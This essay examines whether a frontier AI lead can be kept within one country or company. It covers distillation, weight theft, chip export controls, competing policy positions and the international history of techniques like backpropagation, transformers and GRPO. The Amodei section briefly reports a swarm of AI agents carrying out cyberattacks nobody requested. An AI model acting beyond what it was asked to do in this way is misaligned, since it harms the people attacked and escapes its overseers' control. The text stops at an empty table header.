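# Cumulative innovation in AI and whether a frontier lead can be kept within one country or company

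## What would it mean to keep frontier AI within one country or company?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. A few companies build them, nearly all in the United States and China, and in late 2026 the American companies are ahead. Each new model builds on techniques that many groups in many countries developed earlier and mostly published. A competitor can also pay for access to the best model on the market and learn from its output. In both Washington and Beijing, it has become a policy question whether the leader (the developer or country with the most capable models) can stop its followers from catching up, and for how long. American officials and companies have proposed tighter limits on exports of AI chips, better defences against spies, and sanctions on foreign developers who train their models on the output of American models. These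 proposals are meant to protect different things, some of which are much easier to keep than others.

### Why inventions spread

Economists call innovation cumulative when each result serves as an input to the next. IPdigIT's *A primer on cumulative innovations* (2014) lists software, electronics, telecommunications and biotechnology among the industries where this is the usual pattern. Inventors find it hard to charge for this kind of knowledge. A company that finds a cheaper way to train a model can sell the model, but anyone who learns the method can use it too, without reducing the company's own ability to use it. The benefit others get without paying the company is called a spillover.

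Scotchmer (1991), in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, turned this into a problem about patents. Most economists had studied inventions one at a time and left out what early inventors give to later ones. In a made-up example, one company spends 100 on a discovery that earns it 70, and a second company spends 20 to turn the discovery into a product that earns 80. Together the projects cost 120 and earn 150, so they are worth doing, but the first company loses 30 and will not start unless the second pays it at least that much. If the law lets the first company demand more than 60, the second has no reason to build the product. Scotchmer examined patents and cooperative agreements between firms as ways to reward both.

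Scotchmer wanted the second company to build on the first one's work, but in the AI debate the aim is often different. A government guarding a national lead would rather the second company didn't build, or built later, so it counts the spillover that makes an early discovery valuable to society as a loss. Ideas also flow in both directions. In 2024 DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases its models openly, published a paper on a new model design, and a former OpenAI employee then applied the paper's training setup to his own models, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translated interview with the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng. A country can in principle keep its own discoveries from spreading and still learn from others, but only while everyone else continues to publish.

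### How developers make a model, and what outsiders can see

Developers start by gathering data. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) describes collections of several trillion words, much of it from the internet. Developers add examples that people write by hand for important uses, rankings in which people or AI models compare answers, and text that AI models generate. Toner heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. A rival can scrape the same internet, but it cannot see the examples the developer paid for or which pages the developer threw out unless somebody leaks or steals that information. In spring 2026, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to leading American developers.

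Pretraining comes next, and it uses a great deal of computing power, or compute. The developer picks an architecture, meaning the design of the network, and trains the network to predict the next fragment of text across the whole collection. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. The final weights are the model, and anyone who has the file can run it. Outsiders can't see pretraining happen, and what they learn afterwards depends on what the company publishes. DeepSeek's 2024 design cut the memory needed by one component to between 5 and 13 per cent of the usual amount, and any competent engineer could read how. But engineers could not get the experience of making it work from the paper. Liang said in an interview translated by ChinaTalk that this had taken a dedicated team months.

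A pretrained model continues a text well but does not reliably answer questions or finish tasks. Developers teach it to do so through further training, called post-training. The model learns from examples of good answers, and in reinforcement learning it tries tasks, such as coding problems, while the developer adjusts it according to how the attempts score. Much of this work is human labour. In Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*, which translates a leaked 2026 recording that Liang has not confirmed, he tells investors that half of DeepSeek's core researchers are labelling data, and that getting the best data is limited more by time than by money. Outsiders do not see the labelling, but they see its results in every answer the finished model gives, and a rival may want to train on those answers instead of paying people to write training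 data. Training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher, is called distillation.

When a developer puts a closed model to use, the model stays on the developer's own machines, and customers send it requests through an app or a programming interface. They get answers but not the weights. They also don't usually get the full reasoning trace (the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer) or the probabilities the model gave to the words it might have written instead. A student model would learn far more from those probabilities than from the chosen words alone. Sokhansanj (2026), in the legal commentary *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, saw no evidence that anyone distilling the American models had obtained the full traces or the probabilities.

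An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code, so that other people can repeat the work as well as run the model. Most well-known open models, including DeepSeek's and Alibaba's Qwen, are open-weight only. Nvidia's Nemotron models come with much but not all of their training data, and Meta released OPT in 2022 with the engineers' logbook of the training run. A follower that downloads a model's weights can match that model immediately and modify it, but to build the next one it also needs the data, code and training methods, which are not in the weights file.

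### Four things a leader could keep

So "keeping frontier AI" could mean keeping the weights, the methods, the outputs or the compute.

The weights are the most valuable single item. For today's leading models, the file is several terabytes by Toner's estimate, so stealing it is awkward but possible. A thief gets everything the model can do without needing the team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it. With distillation, a developer trains on another model's answers but still has to build a model of its own. In principle, weights are also the easiest of these things to keep, because a company can serve its customers without giving them the file. But Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a study from the research group Forethought, warns that the leading developers are not on course to secure themselves against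 a state's spies and would probably need help to do it.

Methods are harder to contain. Some have already been published and can't be made secret again. Those that a company keeps to itself are called algorithmic secrets. Toner describes them as often a few sentences long, perhaps only one, which an intruder could copy from an internal message and which researchers carry in their heads when they change employers. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how the company develops its technology. But knowing a method isn't enough to carry it out. "There are no secrets in technology, but replication requires time and cost," Liang said in the interview that ChinaTalk translated. His example was Nvidia's chips, which in theory anyone could copy, but a new team would take so long to form and catch up with the next generation that Nvidia remains well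 protected. Much of the delay in copying comes from having to acquire tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down.

The leader sells its models' outputs, so keeping them in practice means turning some customers away and monitoring the rest. Fedasiuk (2026) argues in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that nobody could enforce a ban on distillation as such, because any legitimate customer can rearrange a model's answers into training data. A company can look for accounts that behave like data harvesters and close them, but Toner cautions that many ways of detecting them would probably flag legitimate use as well.

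Unlike a file or an idea, a chip is a physical object that can be in only one country at a time. Stealing a chip's design is of limited use without a leading-edge factory, and the Taiwanese company TSMC runs nearly all of those. Some chips still get around export controls, however. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that makes the Claude models, cites a federal case against a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others over the diversion of $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. It adds that American export law covers the sale of a chip but not its use over a network from abroad, so a Chinese company can train a model on restricted chips in a Southeast Asian data centre.

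Keeping a lead within one company also differs from keeping it within one country. A company wants to hide its methods from every rival, domestic or foreign. A government that cares about a national lead loses nothing when an engineer moves from one Californian developer to another, and may gain if both developers improve. Anthropic itself asks for American developers to share more technical information about distillation. Companies and countries can also have different interests in the law. Sokhansanj objects that giving developers new property rights over their models' outputs would serve their commercial interests at the public's expense, by keeping out legitimate domestic competitors as well as foreign ones.

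### What counts as a lead

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, a critique of the AI-race narrative, asks on which capabilities a country is supposed to lead, by how much and for how long. People who argue about the lead often have different quantities in mind. The calendar lag is the time since the leader first had the ability that the follower has now. The capability gap is the difference in their measured ability on a single date. If ability grows at a roughly steady rate, the gap is that rate multiplied by the lag, so when progress doubles in speed, a follower that stays the same number of months behind has twice the capability gap.

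Most comparisons also cover only the models that the public can use. Toner told the senators that frontier developers increasingly rely on their own models, some of them unreleased, to automate their own work. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, only to selected partners, and that September OpenAI cancelled a planned release over safety concerns. Outsiders cannot query an unreleased model, so they cannot distil it, but its weights and the methods behind it are still just as vulnerable to theft. A developer that holds back its best models can therefore be further ahead than the public rankings suggest, though it earns no revenue from customers on those models.

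In July 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) answered American accusations of copying by pointing out that Chinese models are released very close in time to American ones, and that some are ahead in certain abilities. The short interval is some evidence against distillation, because it leaves little time to collect answers from the newest American model and train on them, though Chinese developers could still have used earlier models. MOFCOM's comparison is weaker evidence about who is ahead, because the American developer may have been using its model internally for months before selling access to it.

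### The argument for restriction

People who want to restrict access to leading models, or to the means of making them, rarely set out every step. The argument needs at least these:

1. The leader is ahead.
2. Followers depend on something that they get from the leader.
3. The leader, or its government, can withhold that thing.
4. Withholding it costs the leader less than it costs the followers.
5. The time gained is useful.

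If all five hold for the same thing, the leader has a reason to withhold it. Showing that followers depend on published research and that governments can stop chip shipments doesn't establish this for either one. The argument fails for published methods because nobody can withhold what is already in print. Withholding compute looks feasible, since few factories make the chips, but there is dispute over how much followers need foreign chips and how many they get despite the restrictions. The leader can withhold outputs only by refusing business, and a follower can replace them by paying people to write its training data, which is slower and more expensive. In the thefts that Toner lists, people stole methods, chip documents and training data, but no model weights. On that record, guarding weights prevents a loss that has yet to happen and does not take away anything that followers currently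 rely on.

Dependence also comes in degrees. A follower that loses some input usually slows down rather than stopping, so the second and third premises establish a delay of some length, and the fifth must then establish that a delay of that length is worth having. Six months might be plenty of time to patch critical software before attackers get a comparable model, but far too little to write a treaty.

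The premise about cost is probably not safe to assume. Selling access pays for the next model, so a company that turns away customers gives up some of the money that keeps it ahead. Followers can also retaliate. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies over distillation. Any such measures would count as a cost to the leader.

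### Who holds which position

Anthropic comes closest to asserting the whole argument. In a May 2026 paper, it estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. It argued that Chinese developers have excellent researchers but too little compute, and that they stay close by smuggling in chips or using them abroad, and by large-scale distillation through fraudulent accounts. If the United States and its allies closed both routes quickly, "it may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead". In the paper's favourable scenario, China doesn't match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use the interval to set the rules for AI and to bargain with Beijing over safety from a position of strength. Anthropic hedges the claim with "may be possible". It would also profit from weaker competition, though that doesn't refute its argument.

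Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since put more weight on how the time is used. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for developers to slow the growth of their models' capabilities, because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent it on making models safe. He wants this slowdown without giving up the American lead. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restated the international part of the plan as coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He also acknowledged that a company in front can pull others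 towards better practices with more force, but that being in front speeds up the whole field.

Bauschard reads Amodei as wanting an "overwhelming advantage" and asks how China would react to one. Parrack is more sympathetic, arguing that the United States can slow down without losing its lead because its real advantage is in compute, where it is several years ahead, while in research it is only a few months ahead. But if China can distil American models, steal their weights or copy the secrets behind them, the lead is "functionally illusory", and slowing down is partly meant to allow time to improve security.

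The charge of free-riding is common in Washington and appears in Fedasiuk's title, but his argument is more careful. He wrote in August, weeks after Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released its Kimi K3 model and a White House adviser accused it of copying an Anthropic model. Fedasiuk accepts that distillation helps Chinese developers get reasoning behaviour started in their models, but he thinks it explains less of their progress than many in Washington would like to believe. He credits DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and he regards Moonshot's work on swarms of cooperating agents as the company's own. In his view, stopping distillation would slow China but not stop it. He wants the government to impose sanctions for industrial-scale fraud, such as disguised access to American services, but not for distillation itself.

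Toner, focusing on security, reached a similar view in April. She told the senators that the evidence of Chinese distillation was strong and that distillation clearly helps, but that several other factors, legitimate and illegitimate, matter at least as much, including the inventiveness of Chinese scientists. She worries partly that a campaign against distillation may divert effort from stopping hackers and insiders. She favours measures that help against several threats at once, such as sharing intelligence about attacks.

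Sokhansanj, writing in July, says nobody knows how far distillation advances models near the frontier, or whether it mostly benefits smaller ones. He fears rules that respond to "perceived threats that outpaced the evidence". He would target false identities and evasion of access controls, which may already break American computer-crime law, and have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, study whether distillation spreads dangerous capabilities. If it does, stronger measures could follow. He also points out that the frontier companies themselves built on open-source software and published research.

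Advocates of open models go further and doubt that keeping frontier AI within one country benefits that country. Nathan Lambert helped build OLMo, a family of models released with their data and code. In his October lecture at Harvard, he said that safety and long-term innovation need more openness, and that the United States is losing its hold on the scientific ecosystem "by its closed nature". He said other people want open models for different reasons. Investors want cheap inputs for the companies they own, some people distrust any single group with this much power, and some believe on principle that nobody should control such a technology. On Lambert's view, the fourth premise gets the harms backwards, at least over the long run, because a leader that closes itself off damages the research community that put it in front.

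The Chinese government rejects this framing. "Innovation is not the preserve of any single party," the Ministry of Commerce said in July, adding that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. In September it called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use. In the fuller text, published in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), the ministry accuses Washington of tying the interests of certain companies to national security in order to protect a monopoly on computing power and data. Its position is somewhat awkward because, as the introduction to CSET's translation of the July statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, points out, the ministry flatly denies that Chinese companies distilled American models while arguing that the practice is widespread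 in both countries.

Liang, the DeepSeek founder, is more candid than the ministry about who has learned from whom. In the 2024 interview he said that China had mostly taken what others invented during thirty years of information technology, and that it should become "a contributor instead of freeriding". He said that closed models protect a company only temporarily, and that OpenAI's had not prevented others from catching up. He thought DeepSeek could instead keep its team and the know-how its people accumulate. He sounded much closer to Anthropic on hardware, saying that DeepSeek's problem was the bans on shipments of advanced chips and had never been money.

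## How have AI techniques been built on shared prior work?

Liang Wenfeng said China had mostly taken what others invented, but American developers also get most of their techniques from other people. The techniques used by today's leading companies build on work from Japan, Canada and China, and go back to a Finnish master's thesis.

### From backpropagation to image recognition

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations with adjustable weights. To improve the network, a developer needs to know whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error. Testing the weights one at a time would be far too slow. Backpropagation uses calculus to work backwards through the chain from the error at the output, finding the answer for all the weights in one pass. Developers still train nearly every model this way.

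Several people discovered backpropagation independently. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a history by Jürgen Schmidhuber, credits the first explicit and efficient version to a 1970 thesis by Seppo Linnainmaa, which did not mention neural networks. Paul Werbos suggested using the method to train neural networks in 1974 but published nothing on this until 1981, according to *Neural Networks Regularization Through Representation Learning* (2018). *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) traces the core idea to control theory around 1960 and adds that David Parker reinvented the method in 1985. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it popular in 1986 with experiments in which a network's middle layers learned useful representations. Their group heard of Parker's work only after making the discovery themselves.

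Backpropagation was rediscovered so many times that it's hard to see how one group could have kept it to itself. But even though nobody was hiding it, it took sixteen years to catch on. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) recounts that even after 1986, machine-learning researchers lost interest in it when other techniques did better.

Convolutional networks, which are designed for images, began with research in biology. *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), also by Schmidhuber, starts with David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who in 1962 described two kinds of cell in the visual cortex, one that responds to an edge at a single spot and another that responds to the same edge anywhere within a small area. Kunihiko Fukushima, at the laboratories of the Japanese broadcaster NHK, built a network based on this arrangement in 1980. It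 applied the same small pattern detector across the whole image, so it could recognise a shape wherever it appeared and had far fewer weights to learn. Fukushima did not train it with backpropagation, but in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs in New Jersey used backpropagation to train a network of this type on handwritten postcodes from US mail.

For the next twenty years, researchers had too few labelled pictures and too little compute to get much further. Fei-Fei Li's group at Princeton addressed the shortage of pictures in 2009 by publishing ImageNet. They gathered pictures from search engines, sorted them using WordNet, an existing database of word meanings, and paid online workers to check the labels. From 2010, teams from anywhere could enter an annual contest with the same 1.2 million training images and the same test. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, at the University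 of Toronto, won it in 2012 with a convolutional network now known as AlexNet, trained for about six days on two Nvidia gaming cards. The right label was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses on 15.3 per cent of the test images, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. The team had some new tricks for training, but the design, the method, the data and the chips all came from elsewhere.

Other teams then added more layers, but this helped only up to a point. Very deep networks did worse even on the pictures they had been trained on. In 2015 Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft Research Asia, in Beijing, got around this problem by having each block of layers compute a correction to its input instead of a whole new output. If *x* goes in, *x* + *F*(*x*) comes out, where *F* is what the block has learned, so the block can pass *x* through unchanged when no correction is useful.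 They trained a network of 152 layers and won that year's contest. Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland had published a related design a few months earlier. Nearly every large language model now uses these residual connections, so American chatbots were using a technique from a Beijing laboratory long before anyone accused DeepSeek of copying them.

### From translation to reasoning models

Translation programs of the early 2010s read a sentence word by word, encoded it as a single fixed-length list of numbers, and wrote the translation from that list. They did badly on long sentences. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio, working in Montreal, let the program look back at the whole original sentence while it wrote. Their method, which they called attention, calculated how much weight to give each source word at each step.

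Earlier translation programs that used attention still processed words in sequence, which made poor use of chips that can do thousands of calculations at once. In 2017, eight researchers at Google removed the sequential processing and built the transformer, a network based mainly on attention. They kept residual connections, which had been developed in Beijing, and added a method developed in Toronto for stabilising training. Google published the design and released code.

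OpenAI built its first GPT on the transformer in 2018. Labelled examples were scarce for most language tasks, but plain text was plentiful, so OpenAI pretrained the model to predict the next word in about 7,000 unpublished books and then adapted it to each task with a small labelled set. GPT-2 and GPT-3 were much larger, but their design changed very little.

Bigger models cost more, so developers wanted to predict how well they would perform. In 2017 a Californian laboratory of the Chinese company Baidu found that error falls along a regular curve as training data grows. OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which competitors could read for free, found similar curves for model size and compute. When compute was used well, each tenfold increase reduced the error measure by roughly 11 per cent. Two years later DeepMind, Google's laboratory in London, published a correction,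 also free to read, which found that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained on.

In 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind, already rivals, jointly published one of the main methods for turning a text predictor into a useful assistant. People compare pairs of a network's attempts at a task, a second network called a reward model learns to predict which attempt they will prefer, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the first network so that the reward model scores its attempts more highly. The two companies used the method to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. In 2022 OpenAI applied it to GPT-3, and people preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original with 175 billion. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

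Also in 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that large models solve many more problems if the prompt includes worked examples that show the intermediate steps. This technique, called chain-of-thought prompting, raised the score of Google's largest model from 18 to 57 per cent on school mathematics problems that OpenAI had published. Takeshi Kojima of the University of Tokyo and his co-authors then greatly improved an OpenAI model's arithmetic just by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt.

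OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, combined chains of thought with reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained the model to reason at length before answering, and reported that its performance improved with more training and with more time to think. OpenAI did not publish the method, and it hid the reasoning traces. DeepSeek published its own method when it released R1 four months later.

### Where the parts of DeepSeek-R1 came from

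DeepSeek built R1 in two stages. It first pretrained a base model, described in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek, 2024), then turned it into a reasoning model through the post-training described in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Both papers cite the work they draw on, so the main parts can be listed with their origins.

| Component | Devised by | Year | Country | DeepSeek's own? |
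|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Google | 2017 | US | No |
| Residual connections | Microsoft Research Asia | 2015 | China | No |
| Rotary embeddings, which encode word order | Zhuiyi Technology | 2021 | China | No |
| Mixture of experts | MIT and Toronto; Google at scale | 1991; 2017 | US, Canada | No |
| DeepSeekMoE, with more and smaller experts | DeepSeek | 2024 | China | Yes, as a variant |
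| Load balancing without a penalty | DeepSeek | 2024 | China | Yes |
| Latent attention | DeepSeek | 2024 | China | Yes |
| Multi-token prediction | Meta's Paris laboratory | 2024 | France | No, but adapted |
| Eight-bit number formats for training | Nvidia, Arm and Intel | 2022 | US, UK | No, but adapted |
| ZeRO, which splits training data structures across chips | Microsoft | 2019 | US | No |
| DualPipe, which overlaps calculation and communication | DeepSeek | 2024 | China | Yes |
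| Chain of thought | Google | 2022 | US | No |
| Reward models trained on preferences | OpenAI and DeepMind | 2017 | US, UK | No |
| GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm | DeepSeek | 2024 | China | Yes, simplified from OpenAI's PPO |
| Reasoning from reinforcement learning alone (R1-Zero) | DeepSeek | 2025 | China | Yes |

Most of DeepSeek's contributions are more efficient ways of doing what others had already made work. Its base model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each fragment of text, because a router sends the fragment to a few sub-networks, called experts. If the router keeps choosing the same experts, the rest learn little. Google's systems had discouraged this with a penalty during training, which can interfere with learning to predict text. DeepSeek instead adjusts the router directly, making underused experts slightly more likely to receive the next fragment.

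Latent attention, which took Liang's team at DeepSeek months to develop, reduces the memory a transformer needs. As a transformer writes, it stores two lists of numbers for each earlier word for attention to use, and in a long conversation these lists fill the chip's memory. Google researchers had already reduced this storage by having parts of the network share the lists. DeepSeek's method compresses both lists into a single short one and computes what attention needs from it.

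GRPO simplifies PPO, an algorithm that OpenAI published in 2017. PPO usually trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an attempt is going. GRPO does without it. DeepSeek had the model answer each question 16 times and compared the answers with one another. If *r* is an answer's reward, its advantage is

*A* = (*r* − mean of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group).

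Suppose four of the 16 answers are right and score 1, and the other twelve score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every score equals the mean, so the group provides no information about which answers to prefer.

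For R1-Zero, an experimental model, Guo and colleagues applied GRPO directly to the base model, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. They rewarded it only for correct answers and for keeping to a format. Its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and it began checking its own work and trying other approaches. But its output was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. DeepSeek therefore began R1 with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning and had the resulting model write many more answers. DeepSeek kept the best, combined them with other material into about 800,000 samples, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), and trained on those before a last round of reinforcement learning. This round used reward models, as OpenAI had, but DeepSeek trained its reward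 model for helpfulness on 66,000 comparisons that DeepSeek-V3 had judged.

DeepSeek also relied on computing power and training data, which nobody can get from a paper. Pretraining the base model and turning it into DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model, took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) repeats this figure and gives an estimated cost of $5.5 million, which excludes the earlier research. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages in the training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. They say that they did not include these answers deliberately, and that the base model may have learned from them indirectly.

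Counting the table's rows would exaggerate DeepSeek's contribution, because the transformer matters more than DeepSeek's own DualPipe. Meta had published multi-token prediction, the most recent of the borrowed methods, eight months before DeepSeek released the base model. By late 2024 the American government could have restricted chips or access to OpenAI's models, but it could not have withheld any of the borrowed methods, which were already public.

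### Chinese work in other countries' models

Other developers quickly adopted GRPO after R1 showed how well the method worked. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, replaced PPO with GRPO in a February 2025 update to its Tülu 3 model, and Microsoft used it that spring for one of its small Phi-4 reasoning models. Mistral, in France, trained its first reasoning model with a modified version. Latent attention has spread too. Moonshot used it in Kimi K2, and Mistral's Large 3, released in December 2025, has a design very similar to DeepSeek-V3's.

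Nobody outside the leading American companies knows how much their closed models draw on Chinese research. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites latent attention and GRPO as signs of excellent research judgement at DeepSeek, though it credits OpenAI and Google with more of the biggest advances, including scaling laws and reasoning models. It also points out that companies with a lot of compute can copy from companies with less, most easily when those companies release their models, and that the big laboratories still follow the academic literature. Because an American company need not disclose that a closed model uses a Chinese method, the visible borrowing probably understates how much the United States depends on Chinese research.

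The Muon optimiser was developed in the United States and adapted for large models by Moonshot, a Chinese company that then published its method. An optimiser is the rule that converts backpropagation's results into changes to the weights. Most developers used one called AdamW. In late 2024 Keller Jordan, an American researcher, and several collaborators developed Muon, which evens out the changes within each layer so that a few large ones do not dominate. Jordan described it in a blog post and used it to set records in an online contest to train a small GPT-2-style model as fast as possible, but it was unclear whether Muon would work on a large model. In February 2025 Moonshot found that it did, after two modifications, and that it needed about half as much compute as AdamW for the same result. That July Moonshot released Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights trained with a further modified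 Muon, along with an account of the method.

American companies also build directly on Chinese model weights. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors. In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said its customer-service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor acknowledged that it had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. These companies benefited from Chinese pretraining without paying for it, a kind of spillover that the US government objects to when Chinese companies benefit from American work.

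Those terms may not last. DeepSeek's models and Qwen still have permissive licences, but some newer Chinese models do not. According to Lambert, Moonshot requires a separate agreement from businesses that serve Kimi K3 to customers and earn more than $20 million. He says Zhipu, another Chinese developer, requires the largest companies to pass a security review before using GLM-5.3. He adds that courts have not tested many of these conditions.

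### Preprints, code and benchmarks

Researchers post most AI papers online as preprints before peer review, and anyone can read them the same day. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, examined AI preprints from 2021 to 2025 and found an unprecedented surge after the release of ChatGPT. Academics wrote most of the preprints, and they collaborated with companies much less than they would have if authors had paired up at random. The preprints are therefore a better guide to university research than to work inside the leading companies.

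Researchers also build on shared code. They once had to work out the backpropagation calculations for each new design by hand, but free software libraries such as Theano, from Montreal, and PyTorch now do this automatically. Facebook released PyTorch in 2017, borrowing a central idea from the Japanese library Chainer. Conference authors also now share more of what others need to repeat their work. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) covers 56,800 papers from five leading conferences. The share of experimental papers that documented at least five of seven items useful for reproducing the work, such as code, data and hardware, rose from 8 per cent in 2014 to 43 per cent in 2024.

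Benchmarks, or shared tests, let a follower see how far behind it is without access to the leader's model, if the leader publishes its scores. DeepSeek tested R1 on question sets from American universities, a programming test that OpenAI had refined, and Chinese examinations.

### How far the leading companies have stopped publishing

When OpenAI started in 2015, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) dates its move away from openness to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in stages, and GPT-3, whose weights it did not release. The GPT-3 paper still gave the model's size and described its training data. The GPT-4 report of March 2023 gave neither, and OpenAI cited competition as well as safety as reasons.

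Other companies became more secretive after ChatGPT's release. They had recruited academics partly by promising them they could still publish, but by February 2024 the top firms were asking employees to keep results secret and sometimes to stop publishing, according to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced tougher internal reviews and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing, according to Nolan (2026) in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

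Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, counted generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities. They found some evidence of a general decline between 2023 and 2024, with an especially steep one at Google DeepMind. They think competition explains part of DeepMind's decline, and that its shift from pure research to making the Gemini models probably explains some of it too. They divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, which gave DeepMind 969 papers from January 2020 to March 2025, OpenAI 64 and Anthropic 62. DeepMind therefore accounts for most of the decline in paper counts, and OpenAI always had few papers to cut.

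*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* reports that the share of conference papers with an industry author has also fallen since peaking between 2018 and 2021. Since 2018, however, industry papers have tended to document their work better than academic ones. A possible reason is that companies now publish mainly work that no longer gives them an edge, so they have little reason to withhold details. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that industry-funded papers have fallen by 14 per cent as a share of the total since 2020, while attracting more attention from other researchers.

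AI startups publish very few scientific papers. In a July 2026 *Science* article, reprinted by the blog Roughly Daily, Celina Zhao describes a study of 317 AI companies that had been worth more than $1 billion while privately owned. More than half had never led a scientific paper or preprint, and the 317 companies together accounted for one in every thousand AI papers in 2025. Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more papers or preprints. Chinese companies consistently published more than American ones. The study left out blog posts and technical reports, where many companies now announce their work, so it understates how much they disclose.

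Paper counts also don't measure how much the papers disclose. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, model size, amount of training data or length of training for several of their largest systems. The institute's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that developers' average score on a 100-point transparency index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The 2025 index used different criteria and added four companies, so those changes may explain part of the drop. DeepSeek and Alibaba ranked in the bottom half even though they release their model weights.

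### Will later advances be shared?

Publishing made sense for companies when it helped them attract researchers and they had little revenue to lose. Google patented parts of the transformer, but Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist whom Zhao interviewed, doubts that anyone pays to use the patents. If patents bring in nothing, a company that wants to profit from a method has more reason to keep it secret.

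Withholding research can also hurt the company that does it. The data company Zeki estimates that DeepMind's share of research and engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 per cent in 2022–23 to 18.6 per cent in 2025–26. Zeki's founder told Nolan that the decline coincided with tighter publication rules, though rivals were also offering enormous pay. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, a quarter went to Anthropic and 14 per cent to OpenAI. *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes staff at leading companies as saying that talent moves so quickly that the research might as well be public. Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, disagreed, and thought the retreat from open research was slowing the field. Both could be right, since a method can spread among a few Californian companies without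 reaching a university or a developer in Hangzhou.

This history is also biased towards published techniques, because outsiders cannot trace the others, so the field looks more open than it was. The history does show that Chinese and American developers share a very large stock of methods, but it is much weaker evidence about methods discovered since 2023. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a DeepMind researcher who told the *Financial Times*, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

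## How quickly have rivals reproduced advances whose methods were withheld?

If the leading companies publish less, their rivals will have to work out new methods for themselves. Several cases since 2019 give some evidence of how long that takes. In each, a developer demonstrated a new ability but withheld part of what others would need to reproduce it. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, GPT-3 and o1, and DeepMind did it with AlphaFold, its series of programs for predicting the shapes of proteins. The delays below run from the leader's announcement to the follower's release or, for DeepMind's Gopher, to when DeepMind finished the model.

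| Advance | Withheld | Public | Who reproduced it | Delay | How close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
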